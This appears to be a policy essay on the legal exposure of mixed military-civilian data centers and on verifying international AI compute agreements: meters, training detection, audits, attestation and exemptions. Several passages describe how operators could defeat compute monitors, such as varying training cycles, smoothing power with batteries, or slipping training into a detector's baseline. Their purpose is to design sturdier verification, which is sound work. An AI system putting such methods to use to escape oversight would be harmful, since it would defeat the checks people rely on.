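Sources disagree on how far military and civilian computing can be separated. Moffet and Travers compare a shared data center to a munitions factory in a residential area, and say states should physically separate the two kinds of computing. Buzatu would accept strict compartments within shared infrastructure where full separation isn't possible. Israel has argued that commercial clouds give it storage and computing that state-owned data centers could not supply. Hickey and colleagues, who advise companies, think many providers cannot yet separate military from civilian work. For example, when a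 ministry buys an ordinary commercial service, its use may be distinguishable from civilian use only at the level of the individual user.

UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty requires strict physical separation. It also asks who should take the precautions when one state hosts a data center and another benefits from it. The host usually cannot see what a foreign military runs there, and that military may have no authority over the building.

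The Emirates is reconsidering its own plans. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the planned Abu Dhabi campus will probably become a network of data centers around the country. Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive facilities, including those with military data, inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Moving the military data would reduce the danger to civilian tenants, but it would also concentrate military computing in a few places that an enemy would badly want to find, giving the government a stronger reason to keep them secret.

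### What an admission gives an attacker

Suppose the declaration for the hypothetical 500-megawatt campus also stated that its government hall runs targeting software for the air force. If war breaks out, the enemy can cite the declaration as evidence that the hall makes an effective contribution to military action, and has much less reason to presume that the hall is civilian. The enemy would still need to consider whether that use had continued, because the test applies at the time of the attack and a declaration made in January is weak evidence of how the hall is used in October.

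A vaguer entry gives an enemy less information to support an attack. "Defense tenants" could refer to targeting software or park rangers' records. The details that would make a declaration most informative in peacetime, such as what the military does and in which hall, would therefore also best support a decision to attack.

A declared military share could support arguments for or against an attack. If 5 percent of a building's computing is military, its defenders can reasonably argue under the ICRC view that destroying the other 95 percent would be excessive. Under the American and Israeli view, the 5 percent can make the whole building a target if the work meets the legal test, and the loss of the civilian servers then doesn't count in judging whether the attack is excessive.

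A hall that runs targeting software is legally a military objective whether or not anyone has admitted it. A declaration gives the enemy better evidence of that use, which matters a great deal when the work can't be seen from outside. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that the services a data center supports may be hard to establish even from inside.

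Not declaring military use can also expose sites to attack, and civilian sites may bear much of that risk. On March 11, Iran's Tasnim news agency listed about 30 sites linked to American technology companies as "enemy technology infrastructure". SMEX reports that Tasnim justified the threat by citing the companies' supply of technology to the Israeli military. A building full of retailers' servers could be on such a list because its owner sells cloud services to an army elsewhere. Without reliable information about individual buildings, an attacker that already suspects the owner can easily assume that all of its buildings serve the military.

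A government deciding what to declare would probably give more weight to its military sites than to its civilian ones. The defense ministry holds most of the information about military use and would lose most from an attack on its computers. The companies and customers who would benefit from a clear statement that their building is civilian may not have a say.

### Whether declarations can be made safer

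Large data centers are mostly visible anyway, so declaring one reveals little about its location. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first section of the Abu Dhabi campus. The video showed a map of a site near Al Dhafra Air Base that was not publicly known, and two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. Some military use is also public. The Intercept notes that Microsoft has two cloud regions exclusively for the Defense Department, served by data centers in Des Moines and Northern Virginia.

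But the legal test depends mainly on a building's use, and even Microsoft's information is no more specific than a city or region. A declaration that identified the military hall on a campus of 20 similar buildings would add a lot to what an attacker can learn from a satellite image. It could also help spare the other 19, because an attacker that knows where the military servers are has less excuse for destroying the whole campus.

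States could also keep their declarations confidential, but the recipient would still see the details, and it may be the most likely enemy. If the United States declared its military halls to China, Iran would not learn of them unless the information leaked or China passed it on. But American generals would probably worry more about China knowing than Iran. Confidentiality would not remove the legal effect either, because an attacker may rely on unpublished information.

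A promise not to attack could reduce the risk. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear facilities and promise not to attack them, but both clearly benefit from avoiding a bombed reactor that spreads radiation across the region. A state at war would have much more to gain by destroying a data hall used to direct strikes against its troops, so it is unlikely to promise in advance not to attack one. A promise that covered only civilian data centers would be easier to accept, since the law already forbids attacks on them.

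That makes declarations of civilian-only sites the most promising option. A verified statement that a data center does no military work would make it harder for an attacker to claim an honest mistake, though it would not give the site a new legal status. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicize the civilian nature of their facilities and the harm an attack could cause. An enemy told in a declaration that a building supported three hospitals and a desalination plant could not easily argue later that the harm to patients was unforeseeable.

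The ICRC is developing something similar for cyberspace, a cryptographically secured "digital emblem" that software can read, much as soldiers recognize a red cross on a roof. An internet standards group took up the project in July 2025, and a prototype deployment followed a year later. The emblem is for hospitals, certain humanitarian organizations and other specially protected bodies, so it would not cover an ordinary commercial data center and may do little to protect a mixed one.

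Civilian status does not protect a site from an enemy that attacks it for reasons other than military use. When the Revolutionary Guards described a strike on Amazon as punishment for assassinations, they were threatening the company for its nationality and business ties. A certificate showing that the building served only shops and banks might not have changed their decision. Such a certificate would be more useful against a government that has to justify its targets to its own lawyers, allies or courts.

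A list of civilian-only sites would also draw attention to the sites left off it. If a state has ten large campuses and certifies seven as civilian, a rival will look closely at the other three. The state could avoid this by moving its military work to bases and other places that are already obvious targets, which would also fulfill the duty to separate. But it would have to build and fill those data centers itself and give up much of the spare capacity that made commercial clouds attractive to its armed forces.

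## Ways to check military use without revealing classified work

Moving military work out of commercial data centers would make it easier for governments to let foreign inspectors in, because the buildings would hold no military secrets. It would also help a state meet its legal duty to keep military objects away from civilians.

### Moving military work to separate sites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that states not put AI data centers beside sensitive military facilities. Harack and colleagues recommend the same because an inspector may learn a great deal of military value by walking past an advanced weapon, but little by walking past racks of AI chips. On a mixed-use site, the secrets belong to a tenant, so the same reasoning would mean moving that tenant elsewhere.

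If a country kept its military and civilian computing in separate data centers, inspectors could go almost anywhere in the civilian ones. They would stay outside the fence at the military ones, where they would learn the location and approximate power supply but nothing about the models, data or users. As long as the separation held, the power supply of the military sites would set an upper limit on the country's military computing.

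A separate site needs no new technology, but it is expensive. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of government capacity, or up to about $38.5 million per megawatt. At that rate, a separate 10-megawatt site would cost up to about $385 million. A ministry that already owns its machines could move them and pay mainly for the building, power connection and guards.

The loss of flexibility may matter more than the price. Suppose an air force normally needs 10 megawatts of computing but would need 30 in a crisis. It can try to rent the other 20 from a commercial cloud then, but at its own site it must either build all 30 and leave two-thirds idle most of the time or go without the extra capacity.

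Separate sites also give an enemy a short list of targets. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centers in shipping containers, which inspectors could verify and the armed forces could then move to undisclosed locations. The other state would need to keep monitoring the containers to be sure that nobody had altered them after they left.

As with the military share, the two states would first have to agree on which work counts as military. Even then, a single login could bring some of that work back to a civilian site, so inspectors would still have to check that the civilian sites were doing only civilian work.

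### Inspecting everything except the classified hall

If the military work stays where it is, the two states could agree on managed access, meaning inspections limited to protect secrets unrelated to what is being checked. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows an inspected state to cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off its computers. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Such inspections are few, highly structured and limited to counting particular hardware, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats them as a precedent for data centers.

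On a mixed-use site, inspectors could walk through the commercial halls and count the accelerators while the classified hall stayed closed to them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests examining randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. If an operator had tampered with 25 racks out of 500, inspectors who checked 50 at random would have about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one of the 25.

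Companies may object to inspections as strongly as the military does. According to the same 2025 paper, the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it was worried about trade secrets. A cloud company could have similar worries about its network design.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty that would rely on more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, with measurements of power, heat and network bandwidth at the perimeter. The same approach could be used for the classified hall.

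*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but says it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Meters can run between inspections, although some of the most useful ones still need testing.

### What meters can show about a 10-megawatt hall

A 100-megawatt site might have a sealed 10-megawatt hall. The host declares that all the site's military work is done there. Inspectors are allowed to enter the other halls and put their own tamper-evident meters on the cables, cooling pipes and optical fibers that enter the sealed one. Under the assumptions used earlier for the 500-megawatt campus, the whole site would hold 40,000 accelerators, 4,000 of them in the sealed hall.

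| Measurement outside the hall | What it can establish | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | An upper limit on the hardware running inside | The type of chip and the work it does |
| Heat in the cooling water | Whether the hall has a hidden power source | The same |
| Capacity of the network links | Whether the hall could join a larger training run | What the messages contain |
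| Rapid changes in power | Whether the load has the regular rhythm of training | Whether training is the cause, and its purpose |

Inspectors can check the electricity readings against the heat readings, because almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Removing 10 megawatts of heat takes about 240 liters of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. If the pipes carried away 15 megawatts of heat while the cables supplied 10 megawatts of electricity, the hall would have a second power source.

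A hall's electricity use only loosely limits how much computing it can do. The 4,000 accelerators would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of a leading commercial training run. With the newer chips assumed earlier, the same hall would need about 145 days, and the replacement would not be detectable from its electricity use.

The energy a chip uses per operation also depends on the kind of arithmetic. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 accelerators and found that the most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. They also found that an inspector with only a power meter and a check on the declared work's number format could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity in that format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because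 hidden work may use a faster format. This is a deliberately cautious upper bound, and in the cheating runs they tried, the hidden work was 19 to 41 percent.

The bound falls to 5.9 percent if the inspector can rerun the declared work and several further assumptions hold. One is that the inspector can reliably observe the chips' clock speed, which no inspector can do today. If the result held for a whole site, 5.9 percent of the 36,000 accelerators in the commercial halls would still be about 2,100, more than half as many as in the sealed hall.

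Restricting the capacity of the network links can provide a firmer limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes links with enough capacity for the text that inference produces but not for the data that chips exchange in training. If each of the 4,000 accelerators produces 1,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, the hall needs to send out 16 megabytes a second. At that rate, sending one full update of a trillion-weight model, at 2 bytes per weight, would take about 35 hours, and a training run needs many thousands of updates. A link this slow would make it impractical to combine the sealed hall with the other 36,000 accelerators in an ordinary training run. Methods that exchange less data would weaken this limit, and staff could still carry a finished model out on a drive.

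### Why meters cannot settle training or purpose

During training, thousands of accelerators often compute together and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Power use falls by around 30 percent during each exchange. Inference usually has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that searches for the rhythm of AI training in a data center's power use, even as the rhythm speeds up or slows down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

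The most effective way to hide the rhythm was to vary the amount of work in each cycle. Of the runs that did this, 13 percent escaped detection for a whole day. In small-scale tests, this method required 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

These results come from simulated power data, and the method detects any regular schedule, not just that of training. A hall that processes documents in large batches could have the same rhythm as one that trains a model. Batteries between the meter and the chips could also smooth out the rhythm of real training, and an operator might install them simply to protect the power grid. Inspectors could then put a meter on the batteries.

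The sealed hall needs its own meter, because a meter at the main gate might miss training there. The simulations did not test training that made up less than 20 percent of the measured computing load, and the hall accounts for at most 10 percent of this site's power.

The host may resist a fast meter, because detailed physical measurements of a chip can reveal the design of the model it runs. A slower meter would protect more secrets, but in the simulations, averaging over one second instead of half a second cut the detection rate to 32 percent. The two governments would have to negotiate the meter's speed as well as its location.

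Measuring closer to the chip gives better results. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. After learning the pattern of permitted work, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference, typically within three seconds. But the probe would have to be inside the sealed hall, and someone must first record the permitted work on the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can miss later training and raise no alarm. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level completely hid one kind of disguised training. A commercial cloud would also be harder to monitor because its permitted work changes whenever a customer installs new software.

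None of these instruments can show whether a model being trained is military or civilian, because both kinds of training look the same from outside. Even a perfect training detector would not show whether the host had moved military work into the commercial halls.

### Auditing the operator's usage records

Inspectors could audit usage records to check for military work in the commercial halls. The nearest published proposal is "compute accounting", which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as a registry of what a site's chips have done. Inspectors check the registry and then work out whether the unexplained chip-hours are enough for a violation. The registry would also have to record each customer's category for inspectors to estimate the military share.

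The 100-megawatt site can supply about 350 million accelerator-hours a year. Suppose its records assign 290 million to civilian customers and 21 million to the military, with 39 million idle or under repair. The military share is 6 percent of the site's capacity, or 6.8 percent of the hours used. The declaration has to state which percentage it reports.

An auditor would first compare the total recorded hours with the number of chips, and the busy hours with the electricity bills. The auditor would then take a random sample of the hours recorded as civilian and trace each one to an invoice and a customer. If 1 percent of those hours were really military, and the auditor could recognize them, a sample of 300 hours would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

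The foreign government would learn only the final percentage, or even just that it was below an agreed level. The auditor would not share the customers' names. To prevent an operator from rewriting its logs before an audit, Harack and colleagues suggest cryptographic escrow. For usage logs, the operator would hand over a short digital fingerprint of each month's log, which reveals nothing about the contents. If the auditor later asks for an entry, the auditor can use the fingerprint to check whether anyone has changed it.

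Accounting firms already trace invoices, so much of this work is familiar. Finding an auditor whom the US and Chinese governments both trust would be harder. China might not trust an American with a security clearance, and the United States would not give a Chinese auditor access to defense accounts. Harack and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties could carry out the first checks and the states themselves could take over later. Even a neutral auditor would need permission to see records protected by defense contracts and secrecy laws.

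On a mixed-use site, an audit is most likely to miss military work that reaches the cloud through another company, such as an AI developer that serves an air force. To count that work, the auditor would also need the developer's records. Without them, the audited total is a minimum for military use. The logs from a sealed hall may also be off limits, but the auditor could count the whole hall as military instead.

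Idle time is another gap. The 39 million unused hours in the example would be enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so an audit could estimate the military share fairly well and still fail to rule out one very large secret training run.

### Attestation and jointly trusted data centers

Attestation provides a signed record from the machines of what they did, so that inspectors need not rely on the operator's account. A chip that supports it contains a secret key. When a job starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with the key. Someone elsewhere can then check that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches an approved program. The key must stay secret, because a state that extracted it could sign false records.

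A signed fingerprint shows which program ran, but another government may also want to test the program without seeing it. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center for this purpose, which the states would build and guard together. A check could proceed as follows:

1. The operator hands over fingerprints of its programs, data and models as it uses them.
2. The other state picks some of the jobs for checking.
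3. The operator sends the original files for those jobs to the neutral data center, which confirms that they match the fingerprints.
4. Software that both states have examined reruns part of each job and tests whether it followed the rules.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose using devices separate from the AI chips to fingerprint everything that enters or leaves a data center through its cables. An auditor could later demand the original data for checking. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

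A commercial developer might send its model to be checked in a building that its country's main rival helped design, but a defense ministry is unlikely to send its targeting model there. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers an alternative in which the files stay inside a military site with no outside connection. Special processors attached to the AI chips would check whether the rules were followed, and the site would release only a statement of compliance.

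Such a statement can support a limited negative claim, for example that no training run of more than 10²⁵ operations took place on the sealed hall's 4,000 accelerators between January and June. The other government would not learn what the accelerators did instead. A processor can support this claim because it can count operations and match a program's fingerprint. It cannot detect a military purpose, so it could not certify that "no military work took place here" unless the two states first defined that phrase as a list of forbidden programs or models.

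The claim also covers only the chips equipped with these processors. The state could run a 10²⁶-operation job at another site, on chips without them, and every statement from the sealed hall would still be true. To extend the claim to the whole country, inspectors would have to know where all the other important chips were.

Each side would also have to trust the checking hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a processor, with the device shutting down if the two disagree. They also suggest that inspectors test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and about a 98 percent chance if all 4,000 devices for the sealed hall were compromised. Sampling at the factory would not catch tampering after delivery.

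Some leading AI chips have attestation features, but their makers did not design them to withstand a government that owns the building and has years to attack the hardware. Baker and colleagues expect states to find ways around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. For now, attestation is better suited to pilot projects in commercial halls than in classified ones.

### How three studies treat military sites

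Harack and colleagues address military secrecy most directly. They assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to govern even very sensitive uses. They propose combining separate sites, privacy-preserving checks and, at first, a small number of exemptions.

Baker and colleagues include limits on military AI among the rules their methods might help verify, and they want to protect models, data and code during the checks. Their methods are meant for large-scale computing, so the 4,000-accelerator hall would be large enough, but a small military system running a finished model might not be.

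The two groups disagree about how useful whistleblowers would be. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs one of the methods closest to being ready, though they admit that results depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues assume that such programs can help in open fields such as academic research but not in regulating militaries or secret government projects, where a state can choose loyal staff and threaten potential informants. Their caution seems right for a sealed hall with a few dozen cleared technicians. Whistleblowers would be more useful for revealing military work in the commercial halls, which have more staff with less reason to stay silent.

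In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten do not treat military or classified sites separately. Any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under a control regime, with inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and checks on the work. If these leave too much doubt, the site is shut down as a last resort. This approach is simple and makes no exception for secret work, but the paper explicitly leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, and a demand to put cameras in a warhead laboratory's computer hall would meet all three.

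### Exempting classified halls

The case for exempting classified halls from inspection is that defense ministries would otherwise block the whole arrangement. Inspectors would learn more from examining 90 megawatts of a 100-megawatt site than from having no access. The host would also have less reason to cheat, because it could lawfully keep its secret work in the exempt halls.

But an exemption of unknown size can make the declaration almost worthless. If a state may withhold any hall it calls classified without giving its capacity, inspectors could verify 900 megawatts of commercial computing and not know whether the exempt halls hold another 10 megawatts or 1,000. The state could also reclassify a hall whenever an inspection became inconvenient. On Koopmanschap and Barten's principle, an exempt hall large enough to break the agreement is as much of a problem as a hidden one.

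A capped exemption would answer much of this objection. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement might first exempt a limited number of sites or jobs, then tighten the limits over time. For mixed-use sites, the agreement could set a national limit on exempt capacity, require meters outside each exempt hall, and count all exempt capacity as military.

On the 100-megawatt site, the whole 10-megawatt hall would then count as military use. If an audit also showed that military customers used no more than 1 percent of the other 90 megawatts, military use of the site could not exceed 10.9 megawatts. The other government would know this upper limit without learning anything about the work in the hall.

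Nuclear inspections offer a precedent. Under standard safeguards agreements, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for certain military uses, such as submarine reactors. It must keep the International Atomic Energy Agency informed of the total quantity and composition of that material, but the agency does not learn the reactor's design.

A cap would still reveal some information, because the number and size of exemptions could indicate how much computing goes to military AI, as Harack and colleagues point out. A state could hide this by exempting more halls than it needed, but that would use up its allowance and make its military effort look larger. The boundary meters would also show if a hall was nearly empty.

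A cap of 10 percent of declared power would allow a country with 20 gigawatts to exempt 2 gigawatts, more than Amazon's planned government expansion. A fixed cap in megawatts would keep the exemption from growing with the country's declared power, but it would allow more computing each time the owner installed better chips. Inspectors could not see those chips, so the two governments would have to lower the power limit periodically, based on the best hardware on the market.

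They would also have to agree on what happens in a crisis. A cap on exemptions limits how much computing a state may close to inspectors, but the state may use more than that for military work. If the air force needed 30 megawatts, it could keep 10 in the sealed hall and run the other 20 in commercial halls, where inspectors should record the use at the next audit. The planners would have to accept that record or break the agreement while their rival was watching most closely.
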